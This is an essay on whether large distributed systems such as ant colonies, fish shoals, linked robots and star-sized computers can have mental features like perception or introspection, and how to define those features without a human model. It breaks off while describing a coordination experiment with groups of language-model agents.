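# Which mental features a large distributed system could have, and how to define them without a human model

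## What is being asked, and of what kind of system

A large distributed system has many separated parts that exchange signals and together produce behaviour that an observer can describe as behaviour of the whole. Ant colonies, schools of fish, business firms and computer networks are examples. Biologists and philosophers disagree about whether such a system can have mental features of its own, such as perception, attention or consciousness, or whether only its parts can. They disagree partly about evidence and partly about definitions, because people have mostly defined mental features with humans in mind.

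When the ground under a laboratory nest of clonal raider ants becomes warm enough, the whole colony leaves in a column. Gal and Kronauer (2022), in *The emergence of a collective sensory response threshold in ant colonies*, found that larger colonies leave at higher temperatures, and that in borderline heat individual ants suppress their own assessment in favour of the collective outcome. What would saying that the colony felt the heat add to saying that the ants felt it?

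"The colony felt the heat" might just be shorthand for "most of the ants did". But if each ant reacted independently, it would be hard to explain why, in the experiment, the same heat would empty a small nest and leave a large one occupied. A more careful reading is that only the ants sense heat, but being in a group changes how they sense it. In *Collective Intentionality in Non-Human Animals*, Wilson calls this the social manifestation thesis, which holds that individuals have some psychological properties that appear only when they belong to a certain type of group. He contrasts it with the group mind hypothesis, which holds that groups can have minds in something like the way individual organisms do. In that case, the colony could have a sensory state that no ant has. Wilson leans towards the social manifestation thesis, the weaker of the two, and challenges defenders of group minds to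 identify phenomena that it cannot explain.

A system-level feature is one that someone ascribes to the whole system and that need not belong to any of its parts. Whether "feeling the heat" is one depends a good deal on what "feeling" means. The word can mean a response to temperature or a sensation, and a camera and a thermometer can record only the response.

### The systems

The best experimental evidence comes from insect colonies. Some biologists treat a colony as a single "superorganism" and compare its members to the neurons of a brain. Feinerman and Korman (2017), in *Individual versus collective cognition in social insects*, think this comparison has limits. Neural networks get their power more from their connections than from the complexity of each neuron, whereas a single ant can often process information directly relevant to the whole colony. Ants also lack a clear network structure.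 The paper's examples range from colonies that amplify what one insect can already do to colonies whose abilities emerge only in the group.

A school of fish is more loosely organised, with no nest and no fixed division of labour. Much of the signalling consists of one fish responding to its neighbours' movements.

The parts of nations and firms are people, who have minds, languages and written records. DeDeo (2014), in *Group Minds and the Case of Wikipedia*, argues that explaining what large human groups do, such as Wikipedia's editors, requires attributing mental states to the group itself. A bolder argument is that anyone who thinks consciousness is purely material should count the United States as conscious.

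It is hard to say how many minds a set of linked machines would have. *Introspection in Group Minds, Disunities of Consciousness, and Indiscrete Persons* (Schwitzgebel and Nelson, 2023) describes an "ancillary mind", based on Ann Leckie's science fiction novel *Ancillary Justice*. It is a borderline case between a group of communicating individuals and a single mind. Engineers can increase the bandwidth between machines in small steps, and there may be no step at which several minds become one.

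The largest systems are so far hypothetical. Some astrobiologists have asked whether life and technology could together acquire and use knowledge on a planetary scale. In 1997, Robert Bradbury proposed a still larger system, the Matrioshka Brain, a computer in nested shells around a star. Such systems are useful for testing definitions, though they supply no data. For example, a definition of attention that refers to eye movements can't sensibly be applied to a computer the size of a solar system.

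These systems do not share one mechanism. *The Computational Foundations of Collective Intelligence* (2025) lists several explanations of how groups outperform individuals, including pooling opinions, sharing sensory information, passing knowledge down through generations and dividing labour. It finds none of them comprehensive. Applying a finding about ants to firms therefore requires further argument.

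### Behaviour, function and experience

Debates about these systems often run together three questions that call for different evidence.

The behavioural question is whether the whole acts as if it had the feature. Observation can answer it, though rarely in one trial. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out that, for AI systems that produce text, passing or failing a single test does not establish whether the system has a capacity. The same caution applies to insects. A colony that stays on hot ground may have registered the heat but stayed because of something else, such as its brood.

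The functional question is whether the system has the feature under a functional definition, which identifies a state by what causes it and what it causes, whatever its material. The idea comes from functionalism, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Functionalism* (2004) describes as the doctrine that a mental state's type depends on its role in a system, not on its internal constitution. A functional definition of heat alarm might be a state that rising temperature tends to produce, that other internal conditions can strengthen or weaken, and that tends to make the system leave. An ant, an ant colony or a robot could have such a state, because the definition doesn't mention nerves or skin.

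This may look like the behavioural question reworded. Block concedes in *Troubles with Functionalism* that functionalists can be close in spirit to behaviourists, who define mental states by dispositions to behave. In the simplest version of functionalism, a mental state is a state of a Turing machine, an idealised computer. A table lists the output and next state for each combination of state and input. It describes inputs and outputs in non-mental terms and defines the states only by their places in the table.

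Unlike behaviourism, functionalism considers how internal states interact, and these interactions can differ even when the visible behaviour is the same. Suppose every ant in a nest had the same fixed heat limit and fled on its own once the ground exceeded it. The nest would empty. It would also empty if the ants excited and restrained one another until the colony as a whole left. Someone who saw only the empty nest could not tell the two colonies apart, but only the colony of interacting ants is a candidate for a colony-level heat alarm.

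The last question is about phenomenal consciousness. A system is phenomenally conscious if there is something it is like to be that system, in the phrase the philosopher Thomas Nagel made standard. A person who burns a finger feels pain, for example, while a brick presumably has no experiences at all.

Answering yes to the behavioural question does not settle whether the system has experiences. The two imagined colonies show that systems can behave alike but be organised differently inside, and philosophers dispute whether organisation determines experience. Some functionalists hold that experience is a functional state like any other, so any system with the right organisation has it. Their opponents reply that there could be a "zombie", a creature that matches a human being in every function but feels nothing.

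We can assess the ant colony's response to heat without settling which theory of experience is correct. Even if some functional organisation is enough for experience, a heat threshold is a very simple form of it. Gal and Kronauer note that similar dynamics are abundant in the immune system and in the signalling networks inside cells. Anyone who takes the evacuation of a nest as proof of a sensation would have to say the same of a cell's chemistry, or of a thermostat. Nor does a lack of behaviour show a lack of experience, since a person who lies still and dreams does very little but experiences a good deal.

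People seem to draw a similar line in ordinary speech. Psychologists have found that people are more willing to attribute intentions than feelings to groups. But this is evidence more about the speakers than about the groups, and some cultures are more willing than others to attribute minds to groups.

Asking about one feature at a time is also more practical. Some philosophers prefer the term "distributed cognitive system" to "group mind" because they think nobody really knows what an individual mind is. Memory and decision-making are better understood, and a researcher can look for them in a group without first settling what a mind is.

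### The trouble with a human model

A human model takes the human version of a mental feature as the standard and checks whether a colony or a firm meets it. Although natural, this approach can lead us to miss features the system has or attribute features it lacks.

Anthropomorphism is the error of granting a system a mental feature because its behaviour looks familiar, such as crediting a termite colony with a plan because its nest is elaborate. Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Macrocognition*, a review of the philosopher Bryce Huebner's book of that name, reports his principle: where simple rules for individuals are enough to produce the collective behaviour, there is no collective mentality. Mechanisms inside each termite, together with rules for how their actions combine, explain the nest, so positing a representation at the level of the colony would add nothing to the explanation.

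A human model can also lead an evaluator to deny that a system has a feature because the human form of it is missing. The primatologist Frans de Waal called this anthropodenial. Millière and Rathkopf (2024), writing about language models in *Anthropocentric bias and the possibility of artificial cognition*, call it anthropocentric bias and divide it into two types. An evaluator may overlook a side condition that prevents a competent system from performing well, or may dismiss a system's success because the mechanism behind it is unlike the human one.

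*Bringing Comparative Cognition To Computers* (2025) gives examples of overlooked side conditions in both animals and machines. Some early experiments on object permanence, the ability to keep track of hidden objects, obscured what dogs could do. Language models appeared to struggle with arithmetic on large numbers, which suggested that they could not manipulate numbers at all. Tokenization, the way software cuts text into pieces before the model processes it, caused part of the difficulty, and performance rose greatly when researchers reduced its effect.

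For a colony or a nation, the more serious risk is probably dismissing mechanisms because they are unfamiliar. A colony has no nervous system apart from those of its members, so it does everything by means that no single human uses. A critic who counts this against the colony has decided the question before looking at the evidence.

Assumptions based on humans also enter theories of group cognition. In *Anthropocentric Bias in Theories of Group Cognition*, the philosopher Georg Theiner finds this bias in the presumption that a group must have a mind in the same sense as a human being, if not to the same degree. He also finds it in ideas about the architecture a cognitive system requires, in descriptions of the intelligent behaviour to be explained, and in the criteria for where a system ends. The bias about boundaries is easy to miss. A theorist may look for a boundary around a firm like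 the skin around a human body, although the firm's contractors and rented software are not clearly inside or outside it.

*Questioning Two Common Assumptions concerning Group Agency and Group Cognition* traces the standard view of group agency to the premises that the model case of an agent is an individual organism, typically a human being, and that cognition requires manipulating mental representations. Together they imply that a group's agency depends on representations in its members. That may be right about committees, but assuming it of every possible system would leave very little to investigate.

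The literature on collective intentionality, the power of minds to be jointly directed at objects or goals, also tends to focus on humans. Wilson observes that neither a recent encyclopedia survey of the subject nor the introduction to a recent collection mentions the cognition of non-human animals. Biologists have borrowed terms from the study of humans. Traniello and Avarguès-Weber (2023), in *Individual and collective cognition in social insects*, find that labels such as "swarm intelligence" and "distributed cognition" have proliferated and are partly rooted in psychology.

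Guarding against one of these errors tends to make the other more likely. A researcher who demands more humanlike evidence before crediting a colony with attention will make fewer anthropomorphic mistakes but more anthropocentric ones. Functional definitions only partly help, because an author can still base one on the causes and effects a mental state happens to have in people.

### Whose feature it is

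Even if everyone agreed on a definition of perception, it could still be unclear whether a given case of perception belonged to a group or to its members. Writers on group cognition have different reasons for placing a psychological property at the level of the group, and Theiner has proposed separate terms for the variants: hive cognition, collective cognition and socially distributed cognition. His later commentary, *Collaboration, Exploitation, and Distributed Animal Cognition*, uses the last of these as a general heading and distinguishes varieties by how much each individual has to contribute.

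A shoal of golden shiners, small fish that prefer shade, is at the low end of the range of distributed systems. A single shiner is hardly better than chance at staying in a moving dark patch. It does not detect the direction in which the light is changing, but it swims more slowly in darker water and keeps close to its neighbours. In a shoal, the fish that reach the shade slow down and the others turn towards them, so the shoal follows the light gradient. Larger shoals follow it more accurately.

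When a honeybee swarm needs a new nest site, scouts inspect sites and advertise the good ones by dancing, for longer if the site is better. Other scouts inspect a site themselves before dancing for it, and the swarm moves once enough scouts support one site. The swarm succeeds mainly because it pools many imperfect estimates whose errors cancel out, so each scout must have some ability to judge a site.

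People who hunt a stag together contribute the most individually, because each must represent a goal as *ours*, understand how the roles fit together and keep track of what the others expect.

The shoal is the clearest candidate for a whole with features of its own, because it tracks something that no fish in it can track. The bees are a less clear case, because the swarm's judgement may be only a more reliable version of what every scout already does. The hunters fit Wilson's social manifestation thesis rather well, because the shared intention could be a state of each hunter, though one that a hunter can have only as part of a group.

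Socially distributed cognition in this broad sense is therefore the kind that matters for large distributed systems, but the term leaves open which mental features the systems themselves have. Theiner remarks that it is hardly controversial to call shoals, swarms and hunting parties collectively intelligent if this means only that they respond to their surroundings, divide labour and adapt flexibly to new situations. The controversial claim is that some of them are cognitive systems in their own right, with states and processes distinct from those of their members. Saying that the colony registered the heat, and not just its ants, makes this stronger claim.

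## Ways to define a mental feature without starting from humans

To decide whether a colony or a swarm has a perceptual state of its own, a theorist needs a definition of perception that it could either meet or fail to meet. Most existing definitions don't help much. *Biology, Buddhism, and AI* (2022) observes that most formal accounts of intelligence suit one type of subject, such as humans or rats, at one size and one timescale. A theorist can instead start with a problem that a system has to solve, a simple mind that lacks the feature, the facts of biology, or a measurement. These starting points overlap, and human assumptions can get into all of them.

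### What a machine needs in order to last

In Bradbury's Matrioshka Brain, the innermost shell runs on starlight. Its waste heat powers a larger, cooler shell around it, and so on outwards until the last shell is almost as cold as interstellar space. *Possible Psychology of a Matrioshka Brain* (Schwitzgebel, 2014) considers what the Brain's mind might be like. In a microsecond, the Brain could do far more computation than all the computers on Earth did in a year at the time of that paper.

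Schwitzgebel argues that we can know something about such a mind. He assumes that the designers want the Brain to last and works out what they would have to build into it.

Suppose a comet is heading for the outer shell. The designers could make the shell so tough that the Brain can ignore comets, in which case it might have no outer perception. But toughness takes a lot of resources and may use up computing capacity, so it may be better for the Brain to detect the comet and deflect it, absorb it or open a hole for it. Good prediction and quick detection each reduce the need for the other. Some prediction could be very simple, such as hairs that bend and cause a hole to open. Comparing the likely results of several responses before choosing one is closer to planning.

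The same reasoning yields other features. The Brain would need to detect damage to its structure and errors in its computations, which Schwitzgebel compares to proprioception (the sense of where one's body is) and introspection. It would need memory for its discoveries to inform later processing, probably with several levels of detail and duration. It would also need a fairly stable order of priorities and some record of whether things were going well. Its goals beyond its own upkeep are much harder to predict, and might range from calculating digits of pi to playing endless variations of Pac-Man.

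Each of these is in effect a functional definition. Perception, for example, is whatever registers outside conditions in time for the system to respond, and it doesn't require eyes. Perception would be useful to a system that has to last, but it isn't necessary, because toughness or foresight could take its place. Long survival is therefore weak evidence that a system perceives anything.

Schwitzgebel remarks that the result looks almost human. He allows that this may be a human-centred failure of imagination but doubts it, because the features seem to suit any large entity meant to endure in an imperfect world. A commenter on the essay was less confident, and suggested that the Brain might perceive quantum probabilities directly and not count what humans do as thought. Schwitzgebel replied that it would probably have concepts that humans lack, but that outer perception and short-term and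 long-term memory were still a good guess. His reply is fairly strong for perception, because the comet gives a reason to expect it that doesn't depend on humans. It is weaker for the division between short-term and long-term memory, which is familiar from human psychology, although he offers an engineering reason for that too.

He also makes exceptions. A Brain built as a brief art installation could have almost any psychology. More importantly, his conjectures would not apply to a Brain that great numbers of simple units kept going by blindly rebuilding whatever breaks. Similarly, a real colony that loses foragers to a predator might simply raise more of them, which it could do without perceiving the predator. Anyone who infers a mental feature from a system's durability has to rule out the possibility that the system lasts only by blindly replacing what it loses.

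### Adding a feature to a minimal mind

In *What forms could introspective systems take?*, Kammerer and Frankish (2023) apply an engineering approach to a single feature, introspection. They define it as a process that concerns the system's own current mental states, represents those states, and produces information the system can use to control what it is doing. The system does not have to represent the states *as* mental, so a creature that registered its anger merely as "state 12" could still be introspecting.

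They then imagine a minimal mind, which has sensors and effectors, lives among similar minds, and has perceptions, beliefs and desires but no introspection. An engineer who wants to add introspection has several choices to make:

- **Direct or indirect.** A mercury thermometer responds directly to temperature. The pixels of a weather app also represent the temperature outside, but only through a long series of steps.
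- **Conceptual or nonconceptual.** The output of the new device could be like a belief or like a sensation.
- **Flexible or inflexible.** The rest of the mind may or may not be able to change how the device works. People can learn new social norms, for example, but many visual illusions persist however much the viewer knows about them.

These are all matters of degree, so every possible device has a position in a three-dimensional space. Rival theories of human introspection occupy only some of the positions.

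Kammerer and Frankish describe a creature that would occupy one of the empty positions. It cannot detect its emotions directly, but a subsystem monitors its behaviour and social interactions for signs of emotion and causes it to experience colours. When the creature raises its voice, gestures rapidly and frightens others, it experiences red and so learns that it is angry. This process is indirect, nonconceptual and, in the simplest version, inflexible. Human introspection presumably does not work this way, but the process meets all three conditions.

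Systems can also differ in what they introspect. A person might introspect the belief that a bank card's PIN is 3336, whereas an imaginary creature called a "controller" would introspect only an ability to pay and withdraw money. Other systems might register how much energy a mental state uses or when a belief was formed, much as a personal computer tracks its memory use and changes to its files. A system could also have many uncoordinated introspective devices. Kammerer and Frankish think this might be efficient for artificial systems that are open to attack. A firm could also work this way, with auditors and managers each monitoring its plans but no single place from which the firm surveys itself.

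Kammerer and Frankish keep the definition liberal on purpose, because requiring privacy or a first-person perspective might build in human assumptions. Both are illusionists, who hold that phenomenal consciousness is an illusion, so they take seriously the possibility that people are deeply mistaken about their own minds. For critics who may insist that only conscious states are mental, they offer a second term, "mental*", for states that function like mental states without being conscious, and propose to use both terms. Browning and Veit (2023), in *Studying introspection in animals and AIs*, agree that the field has been too human-centred and offer guidance on how to study introspection in animals and AI systems.

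For large distributed systems, the method's main limitation is that it starts with a minimal mind that already has perceptions, beliefs and desires. Kammerer and Frankish take their standard examples of these from everyday human psychology, though they leave room for variants and analogues. The method can show how strange introspection could be in a system that has beliefs, but we can't use it to determine whether a colony has any.

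### Starting from life

In *The biogenic approach to cognition* (2006), the philosopher Pamela Lyon distinguishes two ways to form a general concept of cognition. An anthropogenic approach takes human cognition as the model and works "down" from it. A biogenic approach starts with the facts of biology and works "up" to humans, by asking psychological questions as if they were biological ones. The two approaches differ in method, and someone who starts from humans need not believe that only humans think.

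In *The Human Stain*, Lyon and Keijzer set out a good case for starting from humans before criticising it. Humans are the only example of cognition that everyone accepts. People also coined words such as "perception" and "memory" to make sense of their own experience, so it is hard to see how anyone could first recognise memory in another species except by its resemblance to human memory.

Lyon and Keijzer reply that a starting point can work like a laboratory stain, which brings out some structures and obscures others. The Gram stain, a violet dye, separates bacteria into two groups because their cell walls differ. Bacteria can exchange genes and coordinate behaviour across the two groups, though biologists once thought the division was a major natural one. Similarly, a "human stain" makes some features of cognition stand out, and researchers neglect the behaviour of simple organisms. The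 two approaches can still complement each other, since people also want to know how the human mind works.

Researchers using the biogenic approach first ask what organisms must do to stay alive, and then what enables them to do it. Lyon draws on theories of self-organisation and autopoiesis (the process by which a living system continually produces and maintains itself) to infer ten principles that constrain any biogenic account. Under this approach, cognition is roughly whatever enables an organism to become familiar with its surroundings, value them and act on them in order to survive and reproduce. A simple example is a bacterium that senses a sugar gradient and swims up it.

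An ant colony would probably qualify too, because it feeds, defends and reproduces itself as a unit. Nations and computers are more doubtful. Lyon and Keijzer consider it irrelevant whether an engineered machine could have the same processes, which is reasonable if the aim is to understand natural cognition. But for a computer around a star, a biogenic definition might only replace a human bias with a biological one. Biology alone also doesn't settle where cognition begins. *On the prospects of basal cognition research becoming fully evolutionary* (2025) describes a "definition-first" approach, in which philosophers choose a criterion and use it to sort organisms, and notes that they have proposed many rival criteria.

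In *Technological Approach to Mind Everywhere* (2022), the biologist Michael Levin denies that minds must be alive or made of any particular material, or that a sharp line separates cognition from "just physics". He compares systems by the scale of the goals they can pursue. He calls how far a system's goals can extend in space and time its "cognitive light cone", a name borrowed from relativity. A microbe follows local gradients over a short period. A rat remembers more and can plan a little, but cannot care about what will happen in the next town in two months. A human can work for the planet's future beyond their own lifetime.

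The 2022 version of the light cone makes clear that its distances represent the size of a system's goals, which in a large system can differ greatly from the range of its senses. The two are easy to confuse, and Levin's earlier paper *The Computational Boundary of a “Self”* (2019) described the light cone partly in terms of the distance over which a system can measure and modify conditions. A network of telescopes collects light from remote galaxies, but its light cone is small if the only goal it pursues itself is keeping its instruments correctly aligned.

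The idea requires a way to tell when a system has a goal. Levin and Resnik (2026), in *Mind Everywhere*, hold that it has one whenever goal-based tools, such as those of control theory, give good prediction and control. They follow William James in defining intelligence as the ability to reach the same goal in more than one way. The minimum is persistence, or continuing towards the goal despite difficulties, and plasticity, which includes reaching it from different starting points. A thermostat has both, while a piece of granite has neither. Levin and Resnik also list characteristics above this minimum, from learning to morality, without giving necessary and sufficient conditions.

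Levin and Resnik extend the approach to ant colonies and economies. On their account, a collection of parts is an agent to the extent that the parts work together towards goals that differ from the individual parts' goals in scale or in kind of problem. One of their examples is a group of ants that manoeuvres a geometric shape through a maze.

Critics often object that thermostats don't really have goals. Levin answers that complex goals must have evolved from minimal ones, and that a simple self-regulating circuit is a good candidate for the "hydrogen atom" of goal-directed activity. But thermostats did not evolve, so his answer covers them only if the same circuit amounts to the same capacity whatever its origin. Levin accepts that premise, but his critics may not.

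Some astrobiologists also apply ideas about self-maintenance to whole planets. They define planetary intelligence as the acquisition and use of collective knowledge at a planetary scale, as part of how coupled systems such as the atmosphere and the biosphere work. They propose looking for five properties: emergence, networks, information that has meaning for the system, complex adaptive behaviour and autopoiesis. For example, a change in the oxygen level has meaning on Earth because living things respond to it in ways that alter the state of the biosphere. A lifeless planet might have as much oxygen, but a change in the level would not be a signal to anything there.

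On this view, a planet with today's technology shows less planetary intelligence than one with only a mature biosphere, because the technology undermines the planet's ability to sustain itself. Even the worldwide response to CFC damage to the ozone layer is only a "nascent" example, since individuals and governments made the decisions. The definition doesn't use a person as its template, but it does use the word "knowledge", and the proposed signs of knowledge in a biosphere are still speculative.

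### Starting from a measurement

An investigator can also define a mental feature by a procedure. She varies something in the system's surroundings, records a response of the whole system, and defines the feature by how the response depends on what she varied. Psychophysics, which measures how responses depend on stimuli, works this way. With a distributed system, she also has to isolate or disturb some of the parts to see whether the pattern belongs to the whole or to each part separately.

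Associative learning, for example, can be defined by a test that doesn't refer to humans. The investigator presents a neutral stimulus together with one that already produces a response, then presents the neutral stimulus alone. If the system responds, it has learned the association. Levin reports that models of gene regulatory networks, in which genes switch one another on and off, can learn in this way, even though such networks bear little resemblance to a person.

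Levin proposes a broader procedure that places systems on an "axis of persuadability" according to which kind of intervention controls them most efficiently. To change what a mechanical clock does, one has to alter its hardware. One can control a thermostat by changing its set point, without knowing how it will reach that temperature. Rewards and punishments work on many animals, and arguments sometimes work on people. Experiments are then needed to determine where an ant colony or an economy belongs. Levin and Resnik add that one has to disturb a system, not just observe it, to find out what it can do. They accept that a system's placement depends partly on the observer's skill.

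The choice of test can bring the human model back in. *The Explanandum*, a chapter by the philosopher Walter Veit, aims to free the study of consciousness from that model, and reproduces a table of animal experiments compiled by Jonathan Birch and colleagues. One experiment tests whether an animal weighs different needs against each other in a "common currency", which could apply to any species. Another, trace conditioning, tests whether an animal can link two stimuli separated by a gap in time. The table includes trace conditioning because it is potentially linked to consciousness in humans. The reason for treating it as evidence of consciousness therefore depends on the human case, even though the procedure can be described without reference to humans.

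A test may also suit one way of life better than another. Cleaner wrasse, small fish that pick parasites off larger ones, try to scrape off a coloured mark they see on themselves in a mirror. Veit points out that such marks matter to cleaner wrasse but may not interest many other animals. An animal that ignores the mark may therefore lack self-recognition, or may just not care about the mark.

### Stoljar's objection

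Liberal definitions have a different problem. In *How Not to Identify a Research Program Concerning Introspection*, Stoljar argues that Kammerer and Frankish's liberal definition does not pick out anything to study. He compares their project to a "science of Tuesdays", a phrase from the title of a review by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. The things that happen on Tuesdays do not form a natural class, so learning about a hundred of them would give no insight into the next.

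Stoljar makes this point with a parody, "bistrospection", which is any process by which a cognitive system represents local restaurants in a way it can use to control its behaviour. Aliens who land outside an Indian restaurant and mistake it for a rival group's fuel store are bistrospecting, because what they represent is in fact a restaurant. Stoljar is also bistrospecting when he looks for nearby restaurants on his phone. It would be absurd to start a research programme on the possible forms of bistrospection, even one that took care not to be human-centred. At best, both cases are representational processes, which are a much wider subject.

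Kammerer and Frankish try to show that their definition excludes some cases. They argue that a scientist who works out her own mental states from behavioural data or brain images is not introspecting, because with current technology this would not usually give her information in time to control her behaviour. Stoljar finds this baffling, because current technology should not matter to an inquiry into possible minds, and "usually" allows exceptions. Jonas Salk tested his polio vaccine on himself, and presumably monitored his physical condition and acted on what he found. Someone could do the same with his own unconscious mental states, and their liberal definition would count this as introspection.

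Stoljar therefore adds two restrictions. The states must be *conscious* mental states, and the process must be *distinctive*, meaning different from the perception and inference that people use to learn about others' conscious states. This rules out the scientist, whatever technology she has. It also allows for variety, since some possible minds might be directly acquainted with their conscious states in roughly Bertrand Russell's sense, although Stoljar doubts that human minds are.

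The narrower definition has drawbacks. Some philosophers, such as Gilbert Ryle, deny that people have any such distinctive process, so the definition leaves open whether even humans introspect. Stoljar readily accepts this. The definition also excludes a system that understands itself by applying its general theory of minds to itself, although several theories hold that people do exactly this. It would probably exclude the creature that sees red when it is angry too, because that creature relies on outward signs of anger. Stoljar regards such exclusions as a gain because, in his view, a theory of mind applied to oneself is still a theory of mind, and its possible forms are a separate subject.

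The restrictions are more awkward for large distributed systems. An investigator would have to establish that a colony had conscious states before asking whether it introspects, which makes a fairly tractable question depend on a very hard one. The word "distinctive" also assumes a system that represents the conscious states of others. A Matrioshka Brain whose nearest neighbour is light years away might have no others to represent, and there would then be nothing to contrast with how it represents its own states. Stoljar takes both restrictions from human discussions of human self-knowledge, one from the Wikipedia entry on introspection and the other from the philosophical literature.

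His objection also applies beyond introspection. Thermostats, cells and economies all show persistence and plasticity, but they may have little else in common. Levin could answer with his example of gravity. Newton used one concept for falling objects and the Moon, and would have missed a powerful unification if he had invented two. On this view, we discover whether a class is natural by checking whether findings about some members hold for others. Control theory does apply to both thermostats and cells, whereas nobody expects to find laws of bistrospection. Kammerer and Frankish could give a similar but weaker answer. They propose concentrating on forms of introspection that efficiently help a system control its behaviour, but concede that what is efficient for one system may be useless to another.

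A definition of perception, attention or humour that is broad enough to cover every possible system may include cases that have nothing else in common, leaving little to study. A narrower definition may pick out a real class, but if the restriction comes from what the feature is like in humans, failing to meet it may show only that a colony or nation isn't a person.

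## When many separated parts count as one system

So far we have assumed that the system's boundaries are known. Skin and a single brain mark the boundaries of a person, but if two ant nests exchange workers along a trail, an investigator has to decide whether they are one colony or two before asking what the colony perceives. The problem is harder for linked machines, because engineers can make the links as weak or as strong as they like.

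### The ancillary mind

Schwitzgebel and Nelson describe their ancillary mind in enough detail to show how the number of minds could vary. A computer called Aleph orbits a planet and stays in constant satellite contact with ten platoons of twenty humanoid robots on the surface. They assume for the sake of argument that computers can have roughly human-like thought and consciousness, and that consciousness depends on how a system processes information.

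If the robots only relay camera and microphone feeds and Aleph does all the thinking, there is one mind with 200 mobile sensors. If the robots do all the thinking and Aleph just passes messages on, there are 200 minds. If Aleph and the robots all think, and their messages carry so little information that each receiver has to interpret them, there are 201. But if the signals are so fast and rich that it hardly matters whether a piece of processing happens in a robot or in orbit, there is one mind spread over 201 places.

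Schwitzgebel and Nelson are most interested in systems that fall between 201 minds and one. In these systems, fast links reach directly into the robots' centres for thought and movement but don't quite make a single mind. Robot A1 might form a plan to pick one flower while Aleph sends it a plan to pick another. Each plan has a strength, and the robot follows the stronger one, wherever it came from. Aleph and the robots pool what they see in a similar way. Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue that such a system may have no definite number of minds. They admit that while writing they kept slipping back into picturing either separate minds in conversation or one mind with subsystems. Other counts are possible, such as 202, if the whole has a mind as well as each of its parts, or ten, one for each platoon.

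Whether the parts count as one system has practical consequences. If A3 makes a promise, either A3 or the whole system could be responsible for keeping it. If A3 jumps into a volcano on Aleph's instructions, this could be a suicide at someone else's command, or something more like one person sacrificing a limb.

Whether the parts count as one mind also affects what meets the previous section's definition of introspection, which required a process to concern the system's *own* mental states. When Aleph checks what A3 currently believes about a field of flowers, that is introspection if they are one mind and communication if they are two. If the number of minds is indefinite, the check is not definitely either.

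### Connecting minds a little at a time

The main argument that the number of minds in a system can be indefinite has the same form as the ancient puzzle about how many grains make a heap. In the argument, two clearly separate minds are connected one small link at a time until they are clearly a single mind. It would be surprising if any one link turned two minds into one, so there are probably arrangements in the middle that are neither definitely two minds nor definitely one. The argument depends on the assumption that the number of minds is determined by how richly the parts exchange information, which is a matter of degree.

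Schwitzgebel and Nelson are interested in persons as thinking things, and they hold that a gap in space is irrelevant if signals cross it without meaningful delay. That condition is easy to meet for robots and a satellite, but much harder for a computer built around a star. Someone could object that the robots and Aleph have 201 bodies and are therefore 201 persons, however engineers wire them together. Schwitzgebel and Nelson don't try to refute this objection, but set it aside because of their focus on thinking.

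Another response is that connection may increase smoothly while its effects change abruptly, as when water cools gradually and then freezes. Perception, memory and action in the ancillary system might switch all at once from a 201-mind pattern to a one-mind pattern. Schwitzgebel and Nelson accept that this could happen, but see no reason to expect it in every possible design, or at exactly the point where the number of minds changes. Engineers could at least test for it in a particular system by adding links and watching for an abrupt change in how the system works.

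The most stubborn opponent, called the discrete phenomenal realist, thinks that facts about experience have no borderline cases. On this view, there either is or isn't something it is like to be robot A1, so the number of subjects must be a whole number even if everything else about the system changes gradually.

One of Schwitzgebel and Nelson's two replies is that, on this view, consciousness could change without a matching change in psychology. A single extra link could take the system from 201 streams of experience to one with almost no change in what it does. The robots would answer questions about their mental states much as before, and none would announce that it had merged with the others.

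Their other reply concerns minds that overlap. Suppose A1 and A2 do most of their thinking in a shared box and a little in their own bodies. The realist has to say either that two minds have the very same experiences, or that the box produces two copies of each. Now suppose the private thinking is switched off. If the two minds then become one, a tiny change in experience has changed the number of minds. In the extreme version, 200 robots each have 999,999 experiences from the box and one of their own, such as a faint shape at the edge of vision. If their minds merge when the faint shapes are removed, removing and restoring the shapes would switch the system between one mind and 200. If the minds don't merge, there are several minds that don't differ in experience or processing.

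These replies show that the view has consequences that are hard to accept, but not that it is incoherent. They will persuade someone who already thinks that experience depends on function. Someone who thinks experience is a further fact, beyond function, may accept the consequences, and integrated information theory has a rule that draws a sharp line of this kind.

Schwitzgebel and Nelson (2025), in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number*, suggest that whole numbers of conscious subjects might be an accident of typical vertebrate biology. Most vertebrates have one densely connected brain with only thin connections to other brains, so people rarely come across intermediate cases. They think the number of subjects may already be indefinite in people with surgically disconnected brain hemispheres, in conjoined twins with overlapping brains,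 and perhaps in octopuses.

Commercial language models are harder to count. *Where is the Mind?* (2026) points out that a provider may process one conversation on several pieces of hardware, and that one piece of hardware may serve many conversations. An investigator who starts with a physical system and then asks whether it is organised like a mind will find no natural candidate. Shiller (2025) describes two coherent positions, that a single cluster of processors can hold many interwoven minds and that it can hold at most one. *Where is the Mind?* prefers to identify the individual with the model as it runs in one conversation, wherever the processing takes place.

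### Testing for a whole with data

Information theory offers a partial way to measure how unified a real system is, which the ancillary mind does not provide. An investigator can pick an outcome and check whether the parts together carry information about it that none of them carries alone.

The simplest example is the exclusive-or of two bits. Each bit is 0 or 1 at random, and the outcome is 1 if the bits differ and 0 if they match. Someone who sees only one of the bits learns nothing, because the outcome is still equally likely to be 0 or 1. Someone who sees both knows the outcome for certain. The information belongs to the pair and to neither bit, and this is called synergy. Other rules distribute the information differently:

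| How the outcome depends on the bits | Information from bit A alone | From bit B alone | From both | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B always match, and the outcome copies them | 1 bit | 1 bit | 1 bit | Redundant |
| The outcome copies A and ignores B | 1 bit | 0 | 1 bit | Unique to A |
| The outcome is 1 if A and B differ | 0 | 0 | 1 bit | Synergistic |

Most real cases are mixtures. Mutual information, written *I*, measures how much knowing one thing reduces uncertainty about another. For two parts A and B and an outcome Y, it splits as follows:

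*I*(A, B; Y) = redundant + unique to A + unique to B + synergistic

The information from A alone equals the redundant part plus the part unique to A, and likewise for B. That gives three equations with four unknowns, so a theorist has to define one of the quantities separately. A common choice is to set the redundant part equal to the information from A alone or from B alone, whichever is smaller.

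Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, applied this method to groups of ten agents running OpenAI's GPT-4.1. In every round each agent picked a whole number from 0 to 50, and the group won if the numbers added up to a hidden target. The agents did not know how many others there were or what they had guessed. They learned only whether the total was too high or too low.

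The game is hard because identical agents get stuck. If the target is 87 and all ten agents guess 8, the total is 80, which is too low. If they all move to 9, the total is 90, which is too high. They can win only if some guess differently from others, for example if seven guess 9 and three guess 8. In preliminary runs with groups of 3 to 15 agents, each extra member reduced the odds of success by about 8%.

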